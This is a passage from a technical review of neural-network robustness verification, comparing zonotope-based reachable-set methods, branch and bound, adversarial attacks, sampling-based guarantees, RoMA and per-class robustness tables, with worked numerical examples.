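Both classifiers are robust on the whole perturbation set and have the same true score. A negative score from an over-approximation may therefore be caused by the method rather than the network, and the size of the score doesn't indicate which.

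The error depends on the perturbation set, so it also affects comparisons between positive scores. In the original network, with a cube of size ε around (0, 0), the true score is 2.5 − 2ε, a single zonotope gives 2.5 − 3ε, and intervals give 2.5 − 4ε. These scores are positive for ε below 1.25, about 0.83, and 0.625 respectively. A single zonotope would have no error if there were no unstable neurons. An input with many unstable neurons around it can therefore get a lower computed score than an input with few, even when their true scores are equal.

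### The cost of splitting

Every unstable neuron can double the number of pieces, so a network with n hidden neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ pieces. Kopetzki and Günnemann give this limit as 2¹⁵⁰, or about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵, for a network with five hidden layers of 30 neurons. They measured the running time of RsO on the Wine dataset and found that it grew in proportion to the number of pieces.

RsO also creates pieces for quadrants that the zonotope never enters, because it counts quadrants from each neuron's range separately. For example, a line segment along which 30 neurons change sign passes through at most 31 quadrants, but RsO would build 2³⁰ pieces, about a billion. A free set is almost such a segment if it changes all features together and has very little independent variation.

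Two caps keep the number of pieces manageable. The first limits how many pieces one zonotope can produce in one ReLU step. If a zonotope would exceed this cap, RsO replaces it with a single box instead of splitting it. The box is built from each neuron's interval with the negative part removed. The second cap, B, limits the total number of pieces. When there are more than B, RsO keeps the B − 1 largest and replaces the rest with one box that encloses them all.

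Both caps preserve soundness, but precision can drop abruptly. In the original two-input network, a per-step cap of 3 makes RsO fall back to intervals, and the score drops from 0.5 to −1.5, below the score from a single zonotope. A total cap of 2 has the same effect, because RsO keeps the diamond and merges the other three pieces into a box from −2 to 2 in both coordinates, on which y_b reaches 4.

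Kopetzki and Günnemann tested how the caps affect certification on the network with five layers of 30 neurons, trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of greyscale pictures of clothing. The number of inputs they could certify rose with the per-step cap and also with the total cap, but only up to a total of 10,000 pieces. They recommend a per-step cap as large as the computer can handle and a total cap no larger than necessary.

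### The original experiments

The networks in the 2020–21 experiments were tiny even for the time. For Iris, a dataset of flower measurements with four features and three classes, Kopetzki and Günnemann trained networks with one to five hidden layers of 4 neurons each. Their networks for classifying wines, breast tissue samples and breast cancers had layers of 6 to 10 neurons. The MNIST network had a single hidden layer of 15 neurons, which limits RsO to 32,768 pieces, and the Fashion-MNIST networks had either one layer of 15 neurons or five layers of 30. The test sets contained between 30 and 200 inputs.

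For both image datasets, they also reduced the 784 pixels to 30 features by principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of fixed patterns. Each feature measures how strongly one pattern is present. A cube in these features contains only changes that are mixtures of the 30 patterns, so it generally excludes a change to a single pixel, and the same ε affects some pixels more than others. The scores and certificates are therefore not comparable with results for pixel perturbations of the same size.

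The free sets no longer represent uniform brightening either, because raising all 30 features by the same amount adds 30 patterns together. Principal component analysis leaves the sign of each pattern arbitrary, so the combined change depends partly on the signs the software happens to output.

Kopetzki and Günnemann compared RsO with Wong and Kolter's method, DeepZ, DeepPoly, and RefineZono, which tightens zonotope bounds by solving optimisation problems. They counted the inputs on which each method proved that the class could not change. RsO certified about as many as DeepZ, DeepPoly and RefineZono on cubes and boxes, and more on free sets. They describe its running time as competitive for small perturbations and for free sets, and note that RsO computes the whole reachable set while the others are built only for verification.

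They also ran an exact method on the smallest Iris network, which had one hidden layer of 4 neurons, using 29 correctly classified inputs. For cubes with ε between 0.001 and 0.01, RsO certified all 29 in about 0.5 milliseconds. The exact method certified 28 and took about 15 milliseconds. At ε = 0.02, RsO again certified all 29, in 0.58 milliseconds, but the exact method had not finished after three days.

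This comparison is evidence against one implementation, but we can infer little from it about exact verification in general. An exact method can't be less precise than an over-approximation, and the software failed to solve an optimisation problem for the missing input. A lack of computing power can't explain the three days either, since four ReLU neurons have at most 16 sign combinations. Kopetzki and Günnemann suggest that the method was slow because it describes sets by the half-spaces that bound them, so each ReLU step requires exponential computation. Star sets and face lattices were attempts to find a better description.

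### Do free sets favour RsO?

The advantage on free sets is the most striking of these results, but it may be due to how the experiment was set up. Every zonotope is the image of a cube under a linear map. If the free set consists of the points x = c + Gβ, where the columns of G are the generators and every coefficient in β lies between −1 and 1, an engineer can put this formula in front of the network as a linear layer. The new network takes β as input, and its perturbation set is a cube with ε = 1 around zero. Any verifier that accepts cubes can then handle the free set without enlarging it.

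The extra layer merges with the first layer, so the network gets no deeper. If the first layer has weights W and constant b, the merged layer has weights WG and constant Wc + b. A free set on 30 features has 31 generators, one for the joint change and 30 for the small independent changes, so the new network has one more input than the old one.

In the two-input network, enclosing the free set in a cube can make the bounds much looser. If the free set has the single generator (1, 1), then x₁ = x₂ = β, so h₁ = 2β, h₂ = 0, and the true score is 0.5. After the layers are merged, only one neuron is unstable, and a single zonotope and intervals both give 0.5. If the engineer instead encloses the free set in a cube, the cube is the original perturbation set, so the bounds are again −0.5 for the zonotope and −1.5 for intervals.

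Kopetzki and Günnemann explain how they adapted the adversarial attacks in their comparison to other shapes, but not how they gave free sets to the rival verifiers. If they used enclosing cubes or boxes, those verifiers had to solve a harder problem than RsO did. The results on cubes make this a plausible explanation for RsO's advantage on free sets, because RsO also split its sets into quadrants there and did no better than DeepZ or DeepPoly. The experiment shows that RsO accepts any zonotope directly, but not that its ReLU step is more precise on free sets.

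### Branch and bound

RsO splits on every unstable neuron in advance, unless a cap prevents it. Most current verifiers split only when necessary, a strategy known as *branch and bound*. The verifier first computes a quick lower bound on the margin, for example with a single zonotope. If the bound is positive, it stops. Otherwise, it divides the problem into two cases, bounds each, and continues with the undecided cases.

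In the original two-input network, the first bound is −0.5. Suppose the verifier splits on the sign of h₁. If h₁ ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0, y_b is at most 2, and the bound is 0.5, so this case is settled. If h₁ ≥ 0, the bound is still −0.5, so the verifier also splits on h₂, and both resulting cases have a bound of 0.5. The verifier finishes with three cases, whereas RsO needs four pieces. In a larger network, settling a case while 20 unstable neurons are still unsplit avoids about a million pieces.

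A verifier can also split the input set, for instance into the inputs with x₁ below 0 and those with x₁ above 0. Lemesle and colleagues find that this works well for networks with few inputs. For images, splitting the range of one pixel has little effect, and it works better to split on the sign of a neuron's input, an idea they trace to Reluplex. Splitting on neurons makes the method complete, because the network is linear and the bounds are exact once every sign is fixed.

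Branch and bound normally stops as soon as all the bounds are positive. The lowest of them is a valid lower bound on the score but can be far below it. An analyst who wants the score itself has to keep splitting the case with the lowest bound.

*Out of the Shadows* adds a step that reduces splitting. A zonotope's output uses the same coefficients as its input, so a condition on the output translates into a condition on the input. In the example, the single zonotope gives a lower bound of 0.5 − x₁ on the margin. Only inputs with x₁ ≥ 0.5 could have a margin of zero or less, so the verifier can discard the other three quarters of the square.

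On the remaining quarter, h₁ and h₂ range from −0.5 to 2, which makes the parallelograms narrower (λ = 0.8 and μ = 0.4). The highest value of y_b is now 2.4, so the margin there is at least 0.1, which completes the proof without any split. This 0.1 is not a bound on the score, because the verifier has shown only that the discarded inputs have a positive margin. To prove that the score is at least t, it would have to keep every input whose margin might be below t.

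The paper tests this refinement in CORA, a toolbox for computing reachable sets. On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied, the refinement reduced the average number of subproblems from 1,611 to 652. The longest running time fell from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds, but the average rose from 0.7 to 0.8 seconds because each step takes longer. These networks have only five inputs, and plain input splitting is already fast for them. The benefit was clearer on a set of image classifiers, where CORA solved 81% of the problems within the time limit, up from 40%.

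More precision at each step isn't always worth the extra time. After discarding inputs, CORA encloses the remaining ones in a box, which it can compute exactly or approximately. On 45 of the collision-avoidance problems, computing the box exactly instead of approximately reduced the average number of subproblems only from 277.6 to 277.0, but increased the time per problem from 1 second to 823 seconds.

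### Hybrid zonotopes

A *hybrid zonotope* describes many pieces without listing them. It has continuous coefficients between −1 and 1 and binary coefficients that are either −1 or 1, and linear constraints connect the two kinds. One binary coefficient per unstable neuron is enough to represent ReLU exactly, so 100 unstable neurons require 100 binary coefficients instead of up to 2¹⁰⁰ separate zonotopes.

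Computing a score is difficult again, because the simple zonotope formula no longer applies. Finding the smallest margin means solving a mixed-integer linear programme, in which some unknowns can take only two values, and this can take exponential time.

Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, extend the method to convolutional networks, the usual type for images, by rewriting their layers as ordinary ones. They limit the computation with two tolerances. Under the first, they remove neurons that have little influence on the next layer and replace them with an interval that covers whatever those neurons could have contributed. Under the second, they replace the exact ReLU graph with the enclosing triangle when a neuron's range lies almost entirely on one side of zero. With both tolerances at zero, the reachable set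 is exact.

Zhang and Xu tested two MNIST networks on 1,000 images, letting the bright pixels of each image take any value in a dark range. For small ranges, their method verified about the same share of images as α-CROWN, a linear-bound method with tuned slopes. For the largest range, it verified 68.8% of images on the larger network, while α-CROWN verified 66.7%, but it took 3.6 seconds per image instead of 0.7. On a CIFAR-10 network with up to 32,768 neurons in a layer, removing neurons and computing the reachable set took 3.19 seconds on average. The first layer shrank to fewer than 3,000 neurons. They don't report what share of images they verified on this network, so it is unclear whether the sets were tight enough to prove anything.

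### From small networks to larger ones

Lemesle and colleagues ran several methods in PyRAT on the same problems, and the best method depended on the network. The smallest network, with seven inputs and three hidden layers of 25 neurons, detects failures in the mooring lines of offshore platforms. The second group is the collision-avoidance networks. The largest network, with 2.5 million parameters, classifies colour photographs from CIFAR-100 into 100 classes. Only the CIFAR-100 problems concern robustness around a given input, while the others concern properties of the outputs over larger regions. Each cell gives the number of properties proved and the total time.

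| Method | Mooring lines (4 properties) | Collision avoidance (186) | CIFAR-100 (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single zonotope | 0 (0.1 s) | 4 (27 s) | 0 (100 s) |
| Constrained zonotope | 0 (0.2 s) | 42 (137 s) | 8 (262 s) |
| Constrained, splitting inputs | 4 (140 s) | 138 (2,921 s) | 8 (8,216 s) |
| Constrained, splitting neurons | 4 (95 s) | 83 (11,022 s) | 32 (6,277 s) |
| Hybrid zonotope | 4 (6 s) | 22 (18,184 s) | 0 (all timed out) |

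Hybrid zonotopes are by far the fastest successful method on the smallest network, but other methods outperform them as soon as the mixed-integer programmes grow. Splitting inputs works best on the network with five inputs but does not help on photographs, which have 3,072. A single zonotope without splitting proves almost nothing on any of the three networks, even the one with only 75 hidden neurons, where at least 60% of the neurons are unstable on these large input regions.

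Some of the unproved properties are false. Using constrained zonotopes and input splitting, PyRAT found violations of 47 of the collision-avoidance properties, which left one undecided. On CIFAR-100, it found adversarial examples for 12 images. With neuron splitting, it had neither a proof nor an adversarial example for another 56 images after 100 seconds each.

The CIFAR-100 runs also lacked protection against rounding errors, which could turn a slightly negative margin into a positive one. PyRAT can rule this out by rounding every operation in the pessimistic direction, but only on a CPU, and large networks require GPUs. A score just above zero is therefore weaker evidence of robustness when it comes from a GPU run.

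## Bounding the score from above with inner sets, attacks and samples

A low score from an over-approximation may mean that the classifier is fragile or only that the enclosure is loose. An upper bound on the true score helps to tell these cases apart. An under-approximation, or inner set, provides one. It consists of one or more outputs that the network definitely produces on the perturbation set. The reachable set contains all of these outputs, so their smallest margin is never below the true score.

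If L is the score from an over-approximation and U the score from an inner set, then

L ≤ s_b ≤ U.

A positive L proves that the rival class b has a lower logit than the predicted class a on every permitted input. A negative U proves that the prediction is not stable, because b's logit exceeds a's on at least one permitted input. If L is negative and U is positive, the bounds don't determine whether the prediction is stable. In the two-input network from the previous section, a single zonotope gives L = −0.5. Running the network once, on the input (1, 0), gives a margin of 0.5, so the true score lies between −0.5 and 0.5. RsO gives a lower bound of 0.5, so the true score is exactly 0.5.

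Comparing two inputs also requires both bounds, because ranking them by their lower bounds alone can give the wrong order. One input is provably more robust than another against a given rival only if its L is higher than the other's U.

A negative U against b doesn't prove that b wins, despite the wording in *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models*, because a third class may be ahead of both. With an inner set, the output with the worst margin is one the network really produces, so the winner is the class with the highest logit in that output.

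### RsU

RsU, the under-approximation method that accompanies RsO, also divides the space before each ReLU step into quadrants. In each quadrant it looks for a zonotope that fits entirely inside the part of the original zonotope lying there. Ideally this would be the largest one, but searching over all zonotopes is too hard. RsU therefore keeps the original generators, shrinks each by a factor αᵢ between 0 and 1, and shifts the centre. A linear programme chooses the factors αᵢ and the shifts δᵢ:

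maximise α₁ + … + αₘ

with generators αᵢgᵢ and centre c + δ₁g₁ + … + δₘgₘ, subject to

- |δᵢ| ≤ 1 − αᵢ for every generator,
- a lowest value of at least 0 in every coordinate that has to be non-negative,
- a highest value of at most 0 in every coordinate that has to be negative.

The limit on δᵢ keeps the new zonotope inside the old one. A point with coefficient β in the new zonotope has coefficient δᵢ + αᵢβ in the old one, and this lies between −1 and 1. The other two constraints keep the new zonotope in its quadrant. If the quadrant contains no part of the old zonotope, the programme has no solution and RsU skips the quadrant. Otherwise RsU sets the negative coordinates to zero, which is exactly what ReLU does there.

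RsU adds no generators, so even after many layers, the coefficients of an output translate back into coefficients of an input in the perturbation set. A negative score therefore yields a concrete adversarial example, which anyone can check by running the network.

To see the programme at work, lower y_a in the two-input network from 2.5 to 1.5. The rival's logit still reaches 2, so the true score is now −0.5. The first layer produces a diamond with centre (0, 0) and generators (1, 1) and (1, −1). In the positive quadrant, the constraints are

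δ₁ + δ₂ ≥ α₁ + α₂ and δ₁ − δ₂ ≥ α₁ + α₂.

The best choice is δ₂ = 0 and δ₁ = 1 − α₁, which leaves the condition 2α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1. The sum α₁ + α₂ is largest at α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1. The centre moves to (1, 1) and only the generator (1, −1) remains, which gives the line segment from (2, 0) to (0, 2). The rival's logit is 2 everywhere on this segment, so RsU gives a score of 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, the true value. The corresponding inputs are all those with x₁ = 1.

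In the other three quadrants, RsU finds the segments from (0, 0) to (2, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 2), and the point (0, 0). The pieces from all four quadrants form the outline of the triangle of values that the two ReLU neurons can output. The interior is missing, but the score is still exact because the margin is linear on the triangle and takes its minimum at a corner.

With another ReLU layer, the missing interior can matter. Let z₁ and z₂ be the outputs of the two ReLU neurons, and suppose that four further ReLU neurons compute

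y_b = 1 − |z₁ − 0.5| − |z₂ − 0.5|,

while y_a = 0.75. At the input (0.5, 0), both z₁ and z₂ are 0.5, y_b is 1, and the margin is −0.25. On the outline, however, y_b never exceeds 0.5, so RsU reports a score of 0.25 for a classifier that is not robust. A positive U is not evidence of a proof that failed by a small amount. It says only that the inner set contains no counterexample.

The linear programme's objective causes this miss. Kopetzki and Günnemann maximise the sum of the factors because the volume of a zonotope grows with each of them. But the sum can be largest when the zonotope is a line segment, which has zero volume. The factors α₁ = 1/4 and α₂ = 1/2 have a smaller sum, yet they give a rectangle that fills half the triangle and includes the point (0.5, 0.5).

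RsU uses the same caps on the number of pieces as RsO, but drops the smallest pieces without having to merge them. The result is still an inner set, so U remains valid, though it can rise if a dropped piece contained the worst output.

RsO had certified every input on the smallest Iris network, so Kopetzki and Günnemann found no counterexamples there with RsU. RsU took about 0.5 milliseconds for ε up to 0.01 and 2.4 milliseconds at ε = 0.02, probably because neurons become unstable at the larger ε and RsU has to start solving linear programmes.

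Control engineers also compute inner sets by shrinking a template's generators. *Scalable Zonotopic Under-approximation of Backward Reachable Sets for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2021) does this for backward reachable sets, which contain the states from which a controller can steer a system to a target. An inner set is the safe choice there because an outer set could include states from which the controller can't reach the target.

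### Attacks as inner sets of one point

An adversarial attack also gives an upper bound on the score. Projected gradient descent (PGD), one of the strongest standard attacks, starts at the original input or a random permitted one. It repeatedly takes a small step in a direction that reduces the margin, moving back to the nearest permitted input if the step leaves the perturbation set. Every permitted input it evaluates has a reachable output, so the lowest margin among them is a valid U.

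In the two-input network with y_a = 1.5, the margin is

1.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

If x₁ is below −|x₂|, both ReLU neurons output 0, and small changes to the input don't change the logits. The gradient is zero, so PGD starting there never moves and returns a margin of 1.5. This flat region makes up a quarter of the perturbation set. PGD also stalls at the original input (0, 0), where both neurons are exactly at the bend of the ReLU, because standard software sets the slope there to zero. From random starts in the other three quarters, PGD reaches the true score of −0.5.

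Restarting works well here, because the probability that ten independent random starts all land in the flat region is about one in a million. Changing the attack's objective would not help a run that has already stalled, because the logits are constant in the flat region. Anything computed from them, including the ratio that Croce and Hein use, therefore also has zero gradient.

RsU doesn't follow a gradient, so it can't get stuck in flat regions. It also gives scores against all rivals from one inner set, whereas an attack usually targets one rival or whichever is closest. But RsU may have to solve a linear programme for each of an exponential number of quadrants, while a step of PGD takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass through the network.

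Kopetzki and Günnemann compared RsU with PGD, which they adapted to zonotope-shaped sets by projecting each step onto the zonotope. They counted the inputs on which each method proved non-robustness. Neither method can wrongly report non-robustness, so a higher count is better. RsU did about as well as PGD on cubes, slightly better on boxes, and better on free sets.

On free sets, RsU found counterexamples that this version of PGD missed, but a stronger attack might have found them too. Kopetzki and Günnemann don't report how many steps or random starts they used for PGD. An attacker could also use the extra linear layer from the previous section to turn the free set into a cube. Projection would then only require clipping each coefficient to [−1, 1].

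Even a strong attack can fail on a non-robust input. *SoundnessBench* (2024) is a collection of 26 networks designed to make this happen. The networks were trained to misclassify certain perturbed inputs, chosen in advance, while predicting correctly and robustly on most others. They contain 206 of these planted counterexamples, which standard attacks have great difficulty finding.

The hidden counterexamples are meant to test verifiers. If a computed L is higher than a valid U, at least one of the computations is wrong, and a known counterexample gives a U that anyone can check. Verifiers often run an attack before attempting a proof, so a counterexample that is easy to find would not test the proof. If a verifier certifies an input that has a hidden counterexample, the verifier is wrong. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes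 a version of the benchmark with a simple feedforward network and a residual network, whose layers add their input to their output.

### A billion random corners

Random sampling is the simplest way to build an inner set. Kopetzki and Günnemann tested it on an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. Theirs had three hidden layers of 30 or 60 neurons and output MNIST images, so its reachable set consisted of images. On a cube with ε = 0.001, they ran RsO and RsU with at most 1,000 pieces and compared the range of values each method gave for every pixel. They also ran the network on a billion randomly chosen corners of the cube.

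RsO and RsU gave similar ranges, and the true range lies between the two, so both must have been close to it. The billion samples gave ranges only about half as wide as RsU's.

A calculation for a linear output shows why so many samples fall so far short of the worst case. Suppose a pixel's output is a sum over 784 input features with equal weights. Moving every feature by ε in the worst direction changes the sum by 784 units, where one unit is the effect of moving a single feature by ε. At a random corner, the features' effects mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of the change is only √784 = 28 units. The most extreme of a billion draws is typically about six standard deviations from the mean, or 168 units, which is 21% of the worst case. With unequal weights, samples can get closer to the worst case because fewer features have to move in the worst direction at once. The result of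 about one half would fit pixels that depend mainly on fewer inputs.

The test is a good argument against using random sampling to measure the worst case, but it doesn't show that RsU is better than a gradient attack. For a linear output, the gradient gives the right direction for every feature at once, so an attack would reach the worst corner in one step.

### What a random sample can guarantee

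Random samples are more useful for estimating how often a random perturbation makes the classifier fail than for bounding the score. For that estimate, an analyst needs a probability distribution over the perturbation set as well as the set itself.

Suppose an analyst draws N independent inputs from this distribution and records the smallest margin. This margin is certainly an upper bound on the true score, and with high confidence, nearly all random inputs have a margin at least as large. If more than a share η of inputs had a lower margin, the chance of drawing none of them would be at most (1 − η)ᴺ. For η = 10%, this chance falls below one in 100,000 after 110 samples. The analyst can then be 99.999% confident that at least 90% of random inputs have a margin no lower than the smallest one observed. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of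 features.

Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, extend this idea to sets of outputs. They choose a family of simple shapes, such as discs, and use an optimisation method to find one that contains all the sampled outputs. This is known as the *scenario approach*. If the optimisation problem is convex and the shape has k adjustable parameters, then

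N ≥ (2/η)(ln(1/γ) + k)

samples are enough for the following guarantee. With a confidence of at least 1 − γ, the shape contains a fresh random output with a probability of at least 1 − η. The lowest margin on the shape is then a margin that at least a share 1 − η of random inputs reach.

Their main example uses a network with five inputs, two hidden layers and two outputs, with the inputs distributed uniformly on a cube. They fit an ellipse with a fixed orientation, whose centre and size give k = 3. For η = 10% and γ = 0.00001, the formula requires 291 samples. The safety level, which for a classifier can be the margin against a rival class, is at least 42 with the stated probability and confidence.

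The number of samples needed grows quickly as η decreases. With the same shape and confidence, covering all but one in a billion inputs would take about 29 billion samples.

### Why rare adversarial points remain possible

A shape that covers 90% or 99.9% of random outputs can omit outputs the network produces and include others it never produces. It is therefore neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation, and its score can lie on either side of the true one.

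In the two-input network, let y_a be 1.99. The true score is −0.01, so the prediction is not stable. If inputs are uniformly distributed, however, the rival's output exceeds y_a on only about 0.25% of the perturbation set, and 99% of inputs have a margin of at least 0.03. A correct guarantee at the 99% level can therefore give a positive margin even when the true score is negative.

With many features, the gap can be enormous. Consider a classifier for 784-pixel images with the margin

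0.25 − (average change in brightness)/ε,

where each pixel can change by up to ε. Brightening the whole image by ε gives a margin of −0.75, and brightening it by anything more than a quarter of ε is enough to change the prediction. If each pixel instead changes independently and uniformly, the increases and decreases almost cancel. The probability that the average exceeds a quarter of ε is below 10⁻³¹. No feasible number of random samples would reveal the problem, although a gradient attack would find it immediately.

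Anderson and Sojoudi argue that random uncertainty often describes reality better than a worst case does. This is reasonable for sensor noise, which isn't chosen to do the most damage. But the guarantee depends on the assumed distribution. In this example, a change in lighting would cause the failure without any attacker, because lighting affects all pixels together, which independent noise almost never does. An engineer who expects such changes has to include them in the distribution, much as a free set includes them in the perturbation set.

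Some methods combine sampling with formal bounds. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses probabilistic estimates of hidden neurons' values to tighten the linear bounds from the previous section. In the original two-input network, suppose sampling gives an estimated range of −1.9 to 1.9 for each hidden neuron's input, instead of the true −2 to 2. The upper lines then drop slightly, and the lower bound on the score rises from −0.5 to −0.4. This bound is no longer certain, because the lines don't cover neuron inputs outside the estimated range.

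### A good estimate that fails to certify

A close fit to the reachable set doesn't guarantee a useful score. Anderson and Sojoudi demonstrate this with a network that only applies ReLU to each of its two inputs. The inputs are uniformly distributed on a diamond with centre (1, 0) and corners at distance 1. ReLU maps the lower half onto the horizontal axis, so the reachable set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1). An output's safety level is y₂ + 0.5, and the output is safe if this is at least 0. Since y₂ is never negative, every output is safe, and the lowest safety level is 0.5.

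With many samples, the smallest disc around the outputs has a centre close to (1, 0) and a radius close to 1. The disc extends down to y₂ = −1, where the safety level is −0.5, so it fails to certify a network that is safe with certainty. More samples would not help, because the failure comes from the disc's shape.

A larger disc with centre (1, 1) and radius √2 does better. It also contains the whole triangle, but it extends down only to about y₂ = −0.41, so the lowest safety level on it is positive. It includes more outputs that the network cannot produce, but they lie above the triangle, where they do not reduce the lowest safety level.

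Anderson and Sojoudi therefore choose the disc with the highest safety level after subtracting a penalty for its size. With a small penalty, their method certifies this network. In their main example, a strong penalty produced a much tighter ellipse and lowered the safety level only from 42.7 to 42.5. If the size doesn't matter, an analyst can use the smallest sampled margin directly, without fitting a disc. The extra work of fitting a shape is worthwhile only if someone also wants to know where the outputs lie.

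### Conformal reachable sets for large networks

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) applies sampling to segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel of an image. Such a network outputs about 8.3 million logits for a street scene with 720 × 960 pixels and 12 classes. The paper uses *conformal inference*, which derives a guarantee about the next observation from the ranking of past ones.

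In its simplest form, the method uses a batch of sampled outputs to compute a mean and a typical spread for each logit. It then uses a second batch of m outputs for calibration. For each of these, it computes the largest deviation from the mean in any logit, relative to that logit's spread. It sorts the m deviations and takes one near the top as a threshold. The reachable set is the box of all outputs whose deviation is within the threshold.

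In most of their experiments, m is 8,000 and the threshold is the second-largest number. The box is meant to contain at least 99.9% of random outputs. It falls short only if no more than one of the 8,000 calibration outputs came from the most extreme 0.1%. Eight are expected, and the probability of getting at most one is about 0.3%. So with 99.7% confidence, the set contains a fresh output with a probability of at least 99.9%. This guarantee holds for whatever distribution the inputs came from, and it covers all the logits jointly, so the analyst doesn't have to add up separate error probabilities for hundreds of thousands of pixels.

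A box describes millions of related logits only loosely. To get a tighter set, Hashemi and colleagues compress a batch of sampled outputs to their main directions of variation and form the convex hull of the results. They then extend the network with a "clipping block" that replaces each output with the nearest point of the hull. The clipped output usually differs little from the original. Conformal inference gives a box for this difference, and adding the box to the hull produces the final set.

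They call a pixel robust if the predicted class's lowest logit in the set is higher than every other class's highest logit. They bound each logit separately, so computing a robustness score from the same set could confirm that more pixels are robust.

The method needs only the ability to run the network. It took an average of 6 to 18 minutes per image on three networks with 5 to 15 million parameters, which are far too large for RsO and RsU.

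One of their tests also shows directly that a conformal set is not an over-approximation. They built a set meant to cover 99.99% of random outputs from a network with 784 inputs, two outputs and 60 hidden layers, then ran the network on a million new inputs from the same distribution. About a dozen outputs fell outside the set, far fewer than the 100 the guarantee allows. But each of those outputs is reachable, and a score computed on the set doesn't account for them.

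Hashemi and colleagues use uniformly distributed inputs in their experiments, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who picks one particular input. They leave an extension to worst-case distributions for future work. They report that their method left fewer than 0.08% of pixels undecided in another set of street scenes, compared with 5% to 39% for two methods based on randomized smoothing, which certify a version of the network that averages over random noise. But those two methods give a stronger guarantee for the pixels they do decide, because they cover every perturbation up to a given size.

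### RoMA

Aircraft regulators accept component failures if they are rare enough. In *RoMA*, Levy and Katz (2021) want to give neural networks a comparable failure rate. Their score for an input is the probability that a random perturbation does not produce a wrong class with confidence (softmax probability) above a threshold, usually 60%. Unless stated otherwise, the perturbations are uniformly distributed on a cube.

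If failures are very rare, counting them directly would take too many samples, so RoMA extrapolates from a moderate number, typically 1,000. For each perturbed input, it records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong class. If these values follow a normal distribution, their mean and standard deviation determine how often they exceed the threshold. RoMA checks for normality with the Anderson–Darling test. If the values fail, RoMA applies a Box–Cox transformation, which raises them to a suitable power, and tests them again. If they still fail, it returns no score.

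The transformation is essential because, on a standard image network for CIFAR-10, the untransformed values passed the test for fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images. With the transformation, RoMA returned a score for about 90% of them at ε = 0.04, and the whole run took 37 minutes. The average probability of a confident error was 2.9% for cats and 0.6% for trucks.

Passing the Anderson–Darling test means that the sample shows no clear departure from a normal curve. It doesn't prove that the curve fits far beyond the observed values, where the failures of interest lie, so Levy and Katz claim too much when they say the test guarantees the soundness of the scores. Confidence values can't follow a normal distribution exactly in any case, because they never go below 0 or above 1. Their paper mentions an aviation target of one failure in a billion hours. If RoMA reported a failure probability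 that low from 1,000 samples, the figure would depend almost entirely on the assumed curve.

RoMA's confidence threshold also makes its score very different from a margin. In one of the paper's examples, the highest wrong confidence has a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a score of about 96%. But the network misclassifies an image whenever a wrong class has a confidence above 0.5, because the correct class must then have less. By the same normal curve, this happens for about 49% of the perturbed images. Levy and Katz exclude errors below the threshold because a safety-critical system should warn its operator when confidence is low. The score of 96% therefore depends on having such a warning system.

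*Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) checks RoMA against Exact Count, a formal method that computes the probability exactly. It then applies RoMA to language models, which are too large for Exact Count. Agreement on small networks is useful evidence, but it can't confirm that the values follow the same kind of curve in a much larger model.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) uses RoMA as the basis of a certification framework for regulators. It limits the method to random occurrences and failures that originate in the model, and excludes malicious attacks. A regulator concerned about attackers would also need a positive lower bound on the robustness score, because that score can be negative even when the RoMA score is very high.

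## What the scores show about fragile classes and predictions

An analyst can group a ten-class classifier's inputs by class and tabulate their robustness scores separately for each of the nine rival classes. The table has 90 entries, one for each ordered pair of classes. Each entry is usually the share of inputs with a positive score against that rival. Averaging the scores instead would hide failures. For example, scores of 5, 5 and −1 average 3, although the rival overtakes on the third input.

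In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) computed such a table for MNIST using Wong and Kolter's lower bound on the worst-case margin. They trained a convolutional network to resist changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, and it misclassified 3.39% of the unperturbed test digits. Pairs of digits that look alike tend to be less robust. Zhang and Evans failed to certify about 10% of nines against fours and 10.08% of fours against nines, but only 0.26% of ones against nines.

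### Reading the table

The entry for class A against class B can differ from the entry for B against A because the two involve different inputs. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value, Zhang and Evans failed to certify 16.67% of animals against the vehicle classes and 12.07% of vehicles against the animal classes. The failure rate was higher for animals even though each animal had to be certified against only four classes, and each vehicle against six.

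Totals for rows and columns are harder to compare. On MNIST, Zhang and Evans could not certify 22.28% of eights against all other digits, but only 5.24% of the other digits against eight. These totals don't settle whether eights turn into other digits more easily than the reverse, because an eight counts toward the first figure if any of nine rivals causes a failure, while each input in the second is tested against only one. The average entry for eights against a single rival could be as low as 22.28/9, or about 2.5%, which is below 5.24%.

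Zhang and Evans measure the margin from the true class, so images that the network already misclassifies count as failures. Their CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 31.8% of images, which probably explains part of the 57.2% of dogs that they could not certify. An analyst can separate misclassification from fragility by leaving out misclassified inputs or by comparing the table with one of ordinary errors.

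As the perturbations grow, the first rival to overtake a class may not be the one with the lowest score. Suppose a class leads two rivals by 1 and 3, and the perturbations can reduce those leads by up to 0.2 and 1.5, respectively. The scores are then 0.8 and 1.5. If the network is still linear on a perturbation set twice as large, the scores there are 0.6 and 0, so the second rival catches up first. Finding the order in which pairs of classes switch rank therefore requires tables for several perturbation sizes.

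### Which errors matter

In *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models*, Kopetzki and Günnemann analyse a classifier for breast-tissue samples with nine features and six classes. The people who compiled the data consider it crucial to distinguish carcinoma from fibro-adenoma, mastopathy and glandular tissue, but less important to tell those three apart. On box-shaped perturbation sets, carcinoma was robust against every other class, while the three benign classes were not robust against one another. An overall score would have made the classifier look fragile without showing that the weakness was in the less important distinctions.

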